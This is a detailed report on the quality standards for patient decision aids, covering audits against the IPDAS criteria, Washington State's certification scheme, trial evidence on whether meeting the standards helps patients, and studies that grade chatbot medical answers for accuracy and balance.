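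A recommendation may influence readers more than the figures beside it, and IPDAS 5.0 includes "non-directive" in its explanation of balance, so a strict rater would fail such a leaflet as a decision aid. For tests with a clear net benefit, giving a recommendation alongside the figures still seems the best of the three approaches if the leaflet names the body making the recommendation, gives its reasons, presents benefits and harms per 1,000 people over the same period, and says that declining is reasonable. For tests where the harms come close to the benefits or experts disagree, a decision aid without a recommendation is safer.

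An AI assistant can adapt to its reader more easily than a leaflet can. It can ask whether someone wants the official advice, the figures or both, and say who issued the advice. If someone asks only for the advice, the assistant should still mention overdiagnosis, at least briefly, because people who have never heard of it can't ask about it.

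## Compliance and certification

When a health service says its leaflet supports informed choice, patients can't easily check whether the leaflet meets the IPDAS criteria. Researchers audit published aids, and Washington State certifies aids that pass a review. In the audits, nearly all aids meet the criteria for balance, and the most common failures are missing statements about who paid for the aid or when it will be updated. Studies that examine the aids' content more closely find more serious gaps.

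### What the audits found

*Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, the scan in which 96% of aids passed the check for balance, used the essential criteria of IPDAS 5.0. The researchers found 51 free online aids from 2015 to 2025 on decisions that involve both organs, such as whether to take medicine for an irregular heartbeat to prevent a stroke. About three fifths of the aids were American. Two reviewers marked each criterion as present, absent or unclear, and counted "unclear" as a failure.

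| Essential criterion | Aids that met it |
|---|---|
| Balanced presentation | 96% |
| Best available evidence | 88% |
| Publication date | 86% |
| How potential users took part | 84% |
| Complete citations | 80% |
| Funding source | 76% |
| Update policy | 67% |

Only 24 of the 51 aids (47%) met all seven criteria. If aids had failed each criterion independently of the others, about 25% would have met all seven, so the failures must have been concentrated in fewer aids. Some aids missed several criteria, and at least one met only one.

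Older aids did much worse. In *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions*, Durand, Witt and colleagues (2015) applied the 2013 minimum standards to the first 30 aids that developers sent them from a 2009 Cochrane review of trials. Two of four trained raters scored each aid, which needed at least 3 out of 4 on every item. Twenty-five qualified as decision aids, but only three of those also met the certification criteria.

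Most failures were easy to fix. Of the 30 aids, 25 had no update policy, 14 lacked citations, 12 did not describe uncertainty and nine did not disclose their funder. Durand and colleagues calculated that adding an update policy, citations and the funding source would raise the number of aids that passed from three to 11, and that adding a statement of uncertainty would raise it to 17. Developers would not have to change the aids themselves, because the standards accept this information in background documents. But a promise to review an aid every two years meets the update criterion even if the developer never does the reviews.

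The three aids that passed covered an enlarged prostate, back surgery and heart disease. All three came from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, which also paid for part of the study. The funding agreement protected the researchers' independence, and two other aids from the foundation failed, so the foundation's ample funding probably explains the result better than favouritism does.

*A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* (Berghold, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found only five aids on high blood pressure in English or German. The reviewers scored the aids on the 2013 list but did not apply its pass rule. The table shows the result of applying that rule to their scores.

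| Publisher | Equal detail (out of 4) | Six items on risk figures (out of 24) | Certification criteria below 3 | Total (out of 116) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real General Practice (UK) | 2 | 14 | Equal detail, citations, updates, funding | 49 | No |
| Healthwise (US) | 4 | 6 | Updates, uncertainty | 65 | No |
| IQWiG (Germany) | 4 | 16 | None | 78 | Yes |
| NICE (UK) | 4 | 19 | Funding | 84 | No |
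| SHARE TO CARE (Germany) | 4 | 24 | Updates, uncertainty | 87 | No |

IQWiG and NICE are public institutes that assess medical evidence for Germany and England. Only the IQWiG aid passes, although its total score is the third highest. The NICE aid fails because it explains too little about its funding, but readers could probably guess that the money is public.

Berghold and colleagues report the totals as 42% to 75% of the maximum, which makes the weaker aids look better than they are. The lowest mark is 1, so an aid that met none of the 29 items would still get 25%. On a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, the five aids range from 23% to 67%. At least one of the review's authors is affiliated with SHARE TO CARE, whose aid scored highest. Some of that aid's marks rest on facts anyone can check, such as a randomised trial of the aid, but one reviewer did the scoring and a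 second checked it.

Most health information would not qualify for these audits. *Systematic review of effectiveness and quality assessment of patient education materials* (Sunjaya, Bao and colleagues, 2022) assessed 88 leaflets, web pages and other materials on breathlessness. Only five qualified as decision aids under the 2013 standards, and they averaged 61.5 out of 100 on the certification criteria.

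### Why nearly every aid passes on balance

Selection is part of the explanation. The brain and heart scan began with 2,549 records and kept only aids that met the qualifying criteria, which require an aid to describe both benefits and harms. The scan lists balanced presentation among these criteria, although IPDAS 5.0 puts balance in the essential tier. A leaflet that praised a drug and ignored its side effects would therefore have been excluded before anyone scored it for balance.

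The yes-or-no format also hides partial failures. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* used the 2013 criteria and allowed a middle mark. The review identifies the criteria only by code, but if the codes follow the usual order, five of its nine aids gave equal detail, three did so partly and one failed. A reviewer with only two marks might have passed eight of the nine. The brain and heart reviewers evidently accepted thin evidence on another criterion. They passed 84% of aids for describing how users took part, while noting that the descriptions were vague and that few aids reported whether the participating patients had the condition.

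An aid can also pass by giving no information on either side. The Healthwise aid on blood pressure got full marks for equal detail and the lowest possible mark on all six items about risk figures. The Real General Practice leaflet, which gave figures, got only 2 out of 4 for equal detail. An aid without numbers can't present them unequally, so a developer who cared only about the balance item would do best to leave them out.

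Raters also tend to judge what an aid includes, so they can overlook options it omits. Of the four blood pressure aids with full marks for equal detail, only the NICE aid explicitly lists doing nothing as an option. Gheondea-Eladi drew 20 decision trees for aids picked at random from an inventory of 337 that comply with IPDAS, and 12 of the trees had such gaps. For example, an aid on prostate cancer mentions that watchful waiting differs from active surveillance but never describes it. Another, on preventing diabetes, covers the drug metformin combined with lifestyle changes but not metformin alone, and does not explain why.

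Some of these gaps are more serious than others. If no trial has tested metformin alone in people like the reader, a sentence saying so would be enough. A logical tree can also contain branches that no doctor would suggest. Eleven of the 20 aids came from Healthwise, so one weakness in its template could be counted many times. Gheondea-Eladi is the paper's only author, and she reports ambiguous wording in 12 aids in the results but six in the abstract. But her method finds gaps that a general question about balance misses, because the rater must write down what the aid should have covered.

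All 198 aids in the Dutch study by Richter and colleagues had met the 2013 qualifying criteria, but 66 of them used only negative wording for risks, such as the chance of dying. Another 87 used positive wording for some risks and negative wording for others. Only 68 stated the period their figures covered, while 115 did not.

Not all of these habits make an aid unbalanced. Giving death rates for both surgery and radiotherapy may frighten readers about both, but it treats them alike, whereas giving survival rates for surgery and death rates for radiotherapy favours surgery. Richter and colleagues did not report how many of the 87 mixed aids changed their wording from one option to another, the figure most needed to judge balance. Their counts also need some caution, because a table implies that 149 aids described at least one risk in words alone. The text gives 49, and the discussion gives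 a quarter of the aids, which fits the lower figure.

The general balance item detects gross slant, which aids that reach an audit rarely have. Raters would find more imbalances with narrower questions, such as "Do the benefits and harms cover the same period?" or "Does the aid describe what happens without treatment?" A rater can answer these by pointing to a line in the text, and two raters who disagree can look at the same line.

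### How far raters agree

Raters agreed well on overall scores in the first test of IPDASi, but Durand and colleagues found more disagreement among four trained experts. One scored aids 4.6 points below the group's average on the 100-point scale, and two scored them more than 2 points above it. An aid's score could therefore differ by about 7 points depending on who rated it.

Ratings also varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points after allowing for how strict each rater was. The difference between two ratings therefore has a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.6 × √2), and two equally strict raters would differ by more than that on roughly one aid in three. This matters little when comparing the study's lowest- and highest-scoring aids, at 25 and 83, but a good deal when ranking two aids that scored 57 and 60.

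Certification depends on individual items, for which there is much less evidence. None of the audits above reports how often raters agreed about balance. Richter and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and decided not to calculate a rate of agreement. The brain and heart reviewers called in a third person, which produces a final mark but doesn't show how often the first two differed.

A plain percentage of agreement would not help much where nearly every aid passes. Suppose two raters each pass 96% of aids completely at random. They will agree on 0.96² + 0.04², or about 92%, of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

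κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 95% of the aids, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92), or about 0.35 using the unrounded chance agreement rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. So raters could agree on balance for 95% of the aids while mostly disagreeing about which ones are slanted.

Small rating errors also add up when an aid has to pass every criterion. If raters wrongly fail a good aid on each criterion 5% of the time, a treatment aid that deserves to pass all seven essential criteria has about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of doing so. For a screening aid with ten criteria, the chance is about 60%. These figures are rough because real errors are probably not independent, but they are a good reason to let developers respond to the raters before a final decision.

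### How Washington certifies an aid

Washington State certifies patient decision aids through its Health Care Authority. According to the agency, a 2007 state law presumed that a patient had given informed consent if the clinician had used a certified decision aid with them. The agency gained the power to certify aids only in 2012 and began accepting applications in April 2016, so for nine years clinicians could not obtain this presumption through the state's own scheme.

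The process now runs as follows.

1. The agency chooses a priority topic and asks for submissions. Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process* explains that it draws its topics partly from the recommendations of the Bree Collaborative, a group that advises the state on the quality of care.
2. The developer applies, supplies background information and pays a fee. The fee was $3,000 in the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Application for Patient Decision Aid Certification* (2018).
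3. The agency's medical director reviews the aid against criteria derived from IPDAS, with help from an advisory team or outside experts where necessary. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Agency review process and certification*, the director can also certify an aid on the strength of satisfactory scores from a national certifying organisation.
4. The director certifies the aid, declines it, or tells the developer what is deficient and gives them a chance to put it right.
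5. The agency adds a certified aid to a public list, with an expiry date. An aid on breathing and feeding tubes for patients on ventilators, for example, has a certificate that runs for five years from November 2022.
6. For recertification, the developer has to send updated material on time. Otherwise, the agency withdraws the certificate and announces this on its website, according to the Washington State Register (2021).

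The state has certified more than 40 aids. By May 2022 they covered end-of-life care, heart care, cancer screening, joint replacement, spine care and childbirth, according to the National Academy for State Health Policy (NASHP, 2022).

Certified aids can help doctors when a patient sues, arguing that the doctor never properly explained the options. If the doctor used a certified aid as part of shared decision making, the patient needs "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome the record of consent, according to the Washington State Health Care Authority. This is stricter than the usual test in civil cases, which requires showing only that something is more likely than not. The state can also require or prefer certified aids in contracts for the health care it buys.

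Developers apply for certification and pay the fee, but clinicians get the legal protection. A developer gains only if clinics choose its aid because of the certificate, or if a state contract requires one. At the 2018 fee, Healthwise would pay $264,000 to submit all 88 of its aids in the Ottawa inventory, and the state's rules also provide for recertification fees. A hospital that writes an aid for its own doctors has a better reason to apply. Confluence Health in Wenatchee, for example, obtained certificates for its aids on mammograms.

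The scheme still appears to be running in 2026, though some of its certificates have expired. The certificate for the tubes aid lasts until November 2027. The one for an aid on resuscitation in advanced cancer expired in May 2026, according to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aids (PDAs)*, and those for the Confluence aids expired in March. It is unclear whether their developers have renewed them. A Californian health plan's list of aids gives the same March dates, so the certificates have had some use outside Washington.

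Medical evidence can change a lot in the five years a certificate lasts. A trial published in 2023 could overturn the figures in an aid certified in 2022, and the certificate would remain valid unless somebody acted. Raters also certified the current aids before IPDAS 5.0 existed, so the tubes aid can keep its certificate for more than a year after the new criteria came out. A five-year certificate suits a document that stays the same between reviews, but it would be much less informative for an AI assistant, which writes a new answer each time and whose developer may replace the underlying model within months.

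### Why certification has not spread

Washington offers its process as a model for other states, but the agency also describes Washington as the only state that certifies decision aids. National interest in certification dates back at least to the federal Affordable Care Act of 2010, which Durand and colleagues cite as having raised the possibility. In 2015 they still described approval "by an agency as yet not identified". Washington's rules allow for a national certifier, but the state set up its own review process.

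Durand and colleagues identify several problems that any certifier would face, apart from disagreement between raters. The most serious is that the IPDAS criteria do not cover the accuracy of the clinical content, so a certificate could make patients and doctors less likely to check figures that are wrong. Washington can call in outside experts, but a $3,000 fee won't pay for much expert review of each topic.

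Aids for use during a consultation are also hard to judge because the doctor supplies part of the information aloud, so the printed page may omit a benefit that every patient hears about. Durand and colleagues asked for sample transcripts for six such aids but received only one. Several of the aids that failed to qualify were consultation aids. A certifier has to decide whether to judge the page alone, which is unfair to some aids, or the conversation, which varies from one doctor to the next.

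Only two of the nine screening aids met all four of the 2013 criteria for tests, and five did not explain overdiagnosis. Durand and colleagues concluded that the criteria needed review because meeting them would take substantial changes to the aids. The low pass rate is better evidence that the criteria were needed than that they needed review, and IPDAS 5.0 still treats the overdiagnosis criterion as essential.

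English policy has promoted decision aids since a 2010 government white paper, and the NHS repeated the message in its plans for 2012–13. Yet Durand and colleagues, several of them based in Britain, found in 2015 that nobody routinely assessed the quality of the aids. England also relies on public bodies to write them. NICE publishes a blood pressure aid to accompany its own treatment guideline, and IQWiG plays a similar role in Germany. An institute whose main work is reviewing evidence is more likely to get the figures right than a certifier with a checklist, which addresses the most serious of the problems above. But the institute then judges its own aids, and an outside reviewer would have caught an omission like the weak funding statement in the NICE aid.

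## Whether meeting the standards makes an aid work better

Certifying aids makes sense only if an aid that meets the criteria serves patients better than one that doesn't. More than 200 trials have shown that people who use decision aids do better than people who receive ordinary care. There is far less evidence that patients do even better when an aid meets more of the IPDAS criteria.

### What the trials show

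The largest body of evidence comes from *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, most often about cancer screening or treatment for heart disease. Each compared an aid with "usual care", which could be general information, a summary of a guideline, material on an unrelated topic or nothing.

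| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | 95% interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 | High |
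| Decisional conflict: unclear about own values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Regret | No clear difference (1.2 points lower) | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 | High |

Like any relative figure, the ratios in the table are hard to interpret without the rate under usual care. If 30 in 100 people had an accurate idea of the risks under usual care, a ratio of 1.94 would mean 58 in 100 with an aid. If 60 already did, the same ratio would give an impossible 116 in 100, so the ratio can't be the same in every trial.

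Whether patients' choices match their values is the outcome closest to a decision aid's purpose, but it has the weakest evidence. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for lay readers, explains that this evidence is rated no higher than moderate because only about one in ten trials supplied results.

The summary also reports no unwanted effects "such as regret about the decision". A lack of regret doesn't show that an aid was balanced, though, because a patient steered towards surgery by a slanted aid may be content with the surgery. Consultations took 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used the aid with the patient, but no longer when patients used it beforehand. In 161 trials, the reviewers couldn't tell whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid. People may report feeling better informed because they know they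 received it, but this knowledge is less likely to raise their scores on a test.

All of this evidence concerns whole aids. People given a decent booklet usually learn more than people given nothing, whether or not the booklet includes its publication date. Durand and colleagues took their 30 aids from trials in an earlier edition of the same review, and 27 of them failed the 2013 minimum standards. So the good average results probably come largely from aids that a strict certifier would have rejected.

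Trials that compare two versions of an aid would test the standards better, but the Cochrane reviewers have stopped pooling them. The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* excluded trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones, and the 2024 edition includes only comparisons with usual care.

### Whether higher-scoring aids have larger effects

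Another approach is to score aids that researchers have already tested and check whether higher-scoring aids had larger effects. Few people seem to have tried this. In *Toward Minimum Standards for the Certification of Patient Decision Aids*, Joseph-Williams, Newcombe and colleagues (2011) obtained 26 aids from trials in the Cochrane review and had two raters score each one with IPDASi. They then compared the overall scores with the aids' effects on knowledge, accurate risk perception, how well choices matched preferences, participation, and satisfaction with the decision process.

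Aids with higher scores gave people a more accurate idea of the risks (correlation 0.8, *p* = 0.02). No other correlation was significant, but all except one were positive. Joseph-Williams and colleagues took these results as support for the instrument, which several of them had helped develop. The support is thin, because a correlation of 0.8 with a *p*-value of 0.02 implies only about eight trials, and testing five outcomes gives roughly a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that at least one would reach that level by luck.

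Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013), in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge*, looked only at accurate risk perception. They had 17 trials and could score the aid in 16 of them. They used IPDASi's eight items on probabilities rather than the overall score. These items include whether the aid gives event rates, states a time period and avoids one-sided framing.

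Higher-scoring aids again had larger effects (*p* = 0.037), and the score accounted for 28% of the variation between trials. If 30% of people know the right figures without an aid, an aid that scores 40 out of 100 would raise this to about 48%, and one that scores 90 would raise it to about 64%, based on the line that Gentles and colleagues fitted.

However, the researchers had tested the low-scoring aids on people who already knew a lot. Grouping the 16 trials by score shows the problem:

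| Score on the probability items | Trials | People without the aid who knew the right figures | Times as many with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 4 | 54% to 77% | 1.12 to 1.34 |
| 50 to 80 | 6 | 8% to 46% | 1.37 to 5.28 |
| Above 80 | 6 | 16% to 47% | 1.45 to 3.38 |

In all four trials of low-scoring aids, more than half the comparison group gave the right answers, so even an excellent aid had little room to improve the results. The largest effect came from an aid that scored only 54, in a trial where 10% of the comparison group knew the figures. An aid that scored 83 had a much smaller effect in a trial where 47% knew them.

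Knowledge in the comparison group accounted for 52% of the variation on its own. Adding the score raised this only to 54%, and the score was no longer significant (*p* = 0.561). Sixteen trials are too few to separate the effects of two factors that vary together, so the analysis doesn't show that quality is irrelevant. Gentles and colleagues still expect quality to matter, and call their result tentative support for the probability items.

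These two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both drew on the trials in the Cochrane review and Joseph-Williams appears to have supplied the scores for both.

### Sorting trials by a single feature

Other reviewers have divided the trials by whether the aid had a particular feature. Gentles and colleagues cite one such analysis in the 2011 Cochrane review, which found that aids giving probabilities as numbers improved the accuracy of people's risk knowledge more than aids describing them in words.

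Muscat, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Health Literacy in Patient Decision Aids*, found a similar difference for aids designed to reduce cognitive demand, the mental effort of reading and using the aid. Knowledge improved more in trials whose developers reported using strategies to reduce it than in the other trials (*p* = 0.0002). This supports the IPDAS 5.0 criterion on cognitive burden, which recommends plain language, bullet points and simple navigation.

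But Muscat and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, and they could classify developers only by what the developers had reported. A developer who simplified an aid without mentioning it would have been put in the wrong group. The reviewers found 11 of the aids, and all were above the reading level of an American sixth-grader (age 11 or 12), so even the aids in the better-performing group may have been fairly hard to read.

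*Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* compared trials on six features. Aids that gave readers control over the content, for instance through optional sections with more detail, raised knowledge by 0.59 standard deviations, against 0.23 for aids without such control (*p* = 0.008). Exercises that ask people to weigh up what matters to them made no difference to decisional conflict and came with slightly lower knowledge, which could easily be chance. These results don't support the criterion in favour of such exercises that IPDAS 5.0 has added, but the exercises are mainly meant to match choices to values, which the reviewers didn't measure. The reviewers ran a dozen such comparisons, and none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests.

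Subgroup analyses can also produce results that are hard to believe. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis of aids for people with cancer, found that web-based aids raised knowledge by 2.43 standard deviations and brochures by 0.47. The reviewers write that the confidence intervals overlap, but the printed intervals do not (1.22 to 3.64 for web-based aids, 0.07 to 0.87 for brochures). A gain of 2.43 would put the average user of a web-based aid above 99% of the comparison group. It seems more likely that one or two unusual trials produced this figure than that websites teach people five times as much as brochures.

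All these comparisons are between groups of trials that differ in more than the feature being studied. For example, a developer who can afford to add optional sections can probably also afford a good writer. Trials that randomly vary a feature within one aid, as the tamoxifen trial did, avoid this problem, but each covers only one decision.

### Why a link would be hard to detect

Even if better aids have larger effects, researchers could easily miss the difference, partly because aids tend to get similar scores, particularly on the essential criteria. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, the average aid met 5.8 of the seven essential criteria. Scores vary more on the full list of criteria. In *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, aids for early breast cancer met between 31% and 92% of the IPDAS criteria, although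 all of them presented the options and asked patients what mattered to them. The similar scores therefore make the essential criteria nearly useless for predicting effects, but they don't fully explain the weak results for overall scores.

The content of the criteria probably matters more. Of the seven essential criteria that apply to every aid, five require statements about the aid's funding, citations, date, update policy and user involvement in its design. None of these would help a patient remember that 3 people in 100 have a heart attack. Averaging these five criteria with the items on risk figures dilutes any effect those items have.

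The trials also measure the wrong things for testing safeguards against bias. A slanted leaflet can teach people a lot and leave them feeling sure of their choice. It can also improve the match between values and choice. If it persuades people to like a screening test and they then take it, their attitudes and behaviour will match.

Measurement error weakens whatever link remains. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

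observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the measured effects)

IPDASi's overall score had a reliability of about 0.8 in its first test. If the true correlation between an aid's score and its effect is 0.5, and half the variation in trial results reflects real differences between aids, the observed correlation would be about 0.32. Researchers would need roughly 75 trials for an 80% chance of detecting it. Joseph-Williams and colleagues had 26 aids for all five outcomes.

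The 107 trials that measured knowledge would now be enough to test whether meeting the standards makes an aid work better, if somebody scored the aids against them. But the aids can be hard to obtain, and Muscat and colleagues could not get 13 of the 24 they looked for. *Standards for UNiversal reporting of patient Decision Aid Evaluation studies* (2017), which introduced the SUNDAE reporting checklist, also describes significant gaps in what trial reports include about an aid's content, development and delivery. Trials also use many different questionnaires for the same outcome. According to *Are We Improving?*, few of the 86 trials in the 2011 Cochrane review gave details of how well their questionnaires worked.

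### Sheridan's case against unproven standards

Sheridan (2022), in *Translating Evidence Updates to International Standards*, argued that evidence of this quality cannot support compulsory standards. She was responding to the 2021 reviews that IPDAS teams wrote as the basis for the next version. In her view, an authority should set an absolute standard, one that every aid must meet for certification and widespread use, only when there is moderate or high certainty that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms and costs. Without that certainty, a standard could make aids worse, for instance by requiring every developer to include a feature that turns out to confuse people.

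She thought that the reviews often didn't establish what works best. Some instead recorded what developers had done or what experts believed to be best. She preferred evidence from a meta-analysis of large randomised trials, or from one very large trial comparing all the relevant alternatives in the same population. Researchers would split aids into their parts, test versions that differ in only one part, then combine the successful parts into a new aid and test that too. She accepted that the existing standards might be right, but wanted "a little more certainty if I am to be held to an absolute standard".

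Her programme is demanding but possible. If one component adds 2 points to a knowledge score with a standard deviation of 20, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Carling and colleagues recruited almost that many volunteers online for their statin experiment. A design like the tamoxifen trial's can test several components on the same people, as long as the components don't interact much.

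The IPDAS Collaboration has never claimed that each criterion has passed such a test. Stacey and Volk call the standards an "evidence-informed framework", and the founders turned to a vote because few trials had isolated single components. Consensus is useful where trials can't help. A three-week trial would find no benefit from an update policy, which protects patients years later, when the evidence has changed. Trials also can't settle whether patients have a right to know who paid for an aid, and a vote that includes patients is a reasonable way to decide. But this defence of consensus doesn't cover questions such as whether to use icon arrays or common denominators, which trials can answer and have begun to.

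### Whether version 5.0 answers her

IPDAS 5.0 only partly meets Sheridan's objection. The proposed changes draw on two sources, the Cochrane review and the 2021 reviews. The Cochrane review can't support individual criteria because it tests only whole aids, and Sheridan judged the 2021 reviews inadequate. The voting rule sets no minimum certainty of evidence, and Stacey and colleagues' policy brief gives no certainty rating for any criterion.

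Some of the changes fit her position. The voters rejected evaluative labels and made the criterion on uncertainty optional, and 54 of the 71 criteria are not absolute standards in her sense. Two new enhancing criteria cover reporting evaluations in line with SUNDAE and using well-tested questionnaires, which should make it easier to link features to effects. But the number of compulsory criteria has grown from 16 to 17, counting those for screening.

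The two tiers also fit the trial evidence poorly. The items on risk figures are the only ones whose scores have tracked a trial outcome, yet IPDAS 5.0 makes all of them optional. It requires a publication date and an update policy, although no trial supports either requirement.

One fair defence of the compulsory items is that they are easy to meet. Printing a date, for example, takes one line. But if a certifier fails an aid for lacking an update policy and patients get usual care instead, those patients would score about 12 points lower on knowledge, based on the Cochrane figures. The certifier would do better to ask the developer to add the missing sentence.

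Sheridan's most modest request was that the collaboration state how certain the evidence is. It could do this without new trials by printing a rating beside each criterion. Developers with little money could then see that experiments support the advice against relying on words to describe risks, and that the advice to give an update policy is based on judgement.

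## Chatbot medical answers scored with quality instruments

The trials in the last section tested finished aids on patients. A cheaper and common way to evaluate an AI assistant is to have doctors grade its answers to a list of medical questions. These grades can show whether an answer is accurate and clear, but many of the scales don't measure whether it treats the options fairly. Few researchers seem to have applied the IPDAS criteria to chatbots.

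### Decision aids written by chatbots

*Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management* (Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues, 2026) did apply decision-aid standards to chatbot answers. Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows outside it, often causing pain and infertility. It suits a decision aid because no treatment works best for everyone. The reviewers found only five digital aids by health organisations and added five written by chatbots. On 17 October 2025 they sent one short request for a patient decision aid, with no follow-up, to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet 4.5), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. They checked all ten aids against the 2013 qualifying and certification criteria but left out the four screening criteria.

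| Criterion | Health organisations (5 aids) | Chatbots (5 aids) |
|---|---|---|
| States the decision and describes the options | 5 | 5 |
| Describes positive and negative features | 5 | 4 |
| Describes what the consequences are like to live through | 2 | 0 |
| Gives equal detail for pros and cons | 3 | 4 |
| Cites its evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Has a date | 5 | 0 |
| Has an update policy | 2 | 0 |
| Describes uncertainty | 3 | 0 |
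| Discloses funding | 2 | 0 |

The chatbots did slightly better on balanced presentation, but only by one aid. Only Perplexity's aid failed. According to the review's table, it described neither positive nor negative features, but according to the text, it covered both in unequal detail.

Developers could easily fix some of the chatbots' failures, for example by printing the date and the company's name under every answer. An update policy makes little sense for text that nobody will maintain, and Pittet and colleagues suggest that criteria written for static aids may need revisiting.

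The lack of information about uncertainty is more serious because four of the chatbots also covered complementary therapies, which only one of the health organisations did. Many patients use these treatments, so including them makes an aid more complete. But the NICE guideline for England does not support traditional Chinese medicine or lifestyle interventions for endometriosis, because the evidence is insufficient. An aid that describes acupuncture and surgery in equal detail would meet the equal-detail criterion, but if it doesn't describe the evidence for either, readers may think both are equally well tested.

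None of the five chatbot texts is a decision aid on a strict reading of the 2013 rules, because none describes what it is like to experience the consequences. Three of the health organisations' aids fail for the same reason. IPDAS 5.0 also accepts an aid that asks readers which benefits and harms matter most to them, and all the chatbots except Perplexity did that. Four of the texts would therefore probably qualify today, but fail most of the essential criteria.

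The reviewers ran each request once and had no formal training in IPDAS scoring. They describe the request as typical of a real user, which seems doubtful because few patients know the term "patient decision aid". Using that term prompts a chatbot to lay out options with pros and cons. The answer may be less even-handed if someone asks "Should I have my womb removed?" Claude produced two versions in reply to the single request, one with tables and coloured highlighting, so users of the same chatbot may see different layouts.

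### Scales with no item on balance

Most graders use more general instruments, such as DISCERN, a questionnaire for rating the quality of written information on treatment choices. The Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence tool (QAMAI) is meant for chatbots. Raters score an answer from 1 to 5 on each of six items, for a total of 6 to 30. A total of 18 to 23 counts as good and 24 to 29 as very good.

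Skaik, Omoseni and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT models provide higher‐quality but lower‐readability responses than Google Gemini*, used QAMAI to grade answers about shoulders that dislocate repeatedly. In March 2025 they put 21 common patient questions to GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT with an orthopaedic plugin, and Gemini. Three surgeons graded the answers twice without knowing which model had written them. The plugin made no difference, so it is not in the table.

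| QAMAI item | What raters judge | GPT-4o (median) | Gemini (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct and up to date | 4 | 3 |
| Clarity | Comprehensible language and terms | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance | Answers the question | 4 | 3 |
| Completeness | Covers every aspect, including uncertainty | 4 | 3 |
| Sources | Gives reliable references | 1 | 3 |
| Usefulness | Meets the user's information needs | 4 | 3 |
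| Total | | 22 | 19 |

None of the six items concerns balance. Completeness comes closest, since an answer that leaves out an option or its harms should lose marks there. But GPT-4o gave no references in any of its 21 answers and was still rated "good", because its scores on the other five items made up for it. An answer about shoulder surgery that never mentioned physiotherapy could do just as well, scoring 22 if raters gave it 2 for completeness and 4 for everything else.

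The choice of questions also makes imbalance hard to detect. The 21 questions include separate ones on non-surgical treatments, surgical treatments and the complications of surgery, but none on whether to have surgery or wait. A chatbot could answer them all accurately without weighing one option against another.

The surgeons also found GPT-4o clearer than Gemini, but a standard readability formula rated Gemini's answers easier to read. By that formula, readers would need about 15 years of American schooling to understand GPT-4o's answers and about 12 to understand Gemini's. Readability formulas are crude, since they count only syllables and sentence length. Still, surgeons are poor judges of whether patients will understand a word like "contraindication", and none of the raters was a patient.

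*ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy* (Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight studies of ChatGPT's answers about keyhole surgery of the hip, covering models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Raters found 89% of the answers accurate, 84% complete, and 100% relevant and safe. "Safe" meant free of harmful or misleading content, and no study tested high-risk or ambiguous cases. Again, balance was not one of the six domains rated, so pooling the studies does little to show whether the answers were balanced. Balance matters here because the operation is elective and patients need to compare it with the alternatives.

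The reviewers judged all eight studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers chose the questions. Each study used 10 to 30 questions, and in two studies ChatGPT wrote the questions it then answered. GPT-5 got a perfect accuracy score on 25 questions it had written itself. Scores also depend heavily on who grades the answers and which questions are asked. Ten surgeons in one study rated all 20 of GPT-4o's answers as accurate, while two surgeons in another accepted only 19 of 30 from the same model.

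A rating of GPT-4o from March 2025 is weak evidence about its successors, two of which appear in the experiments below. The better studies are still useful because other researchers can reuse their questions and scales on newer models.

All these studies also grade single replies, but patients return to chatbots. For *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept four-week diaries of how they used chatbots while seeking care. They used chatbots to help with decisions, interpret what doctors had told them, prepare for appointments and get emotional support. A later message could correct or reinforce a one-sided answer, and a score for the first reply would not reflect either.

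### Turning probabilities into words

Experiments that change one thing at a time reveal more about presentation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models describe a probability in words. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of the same risk, such as the risk of cancer or of a severe allergic reaction. It then had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

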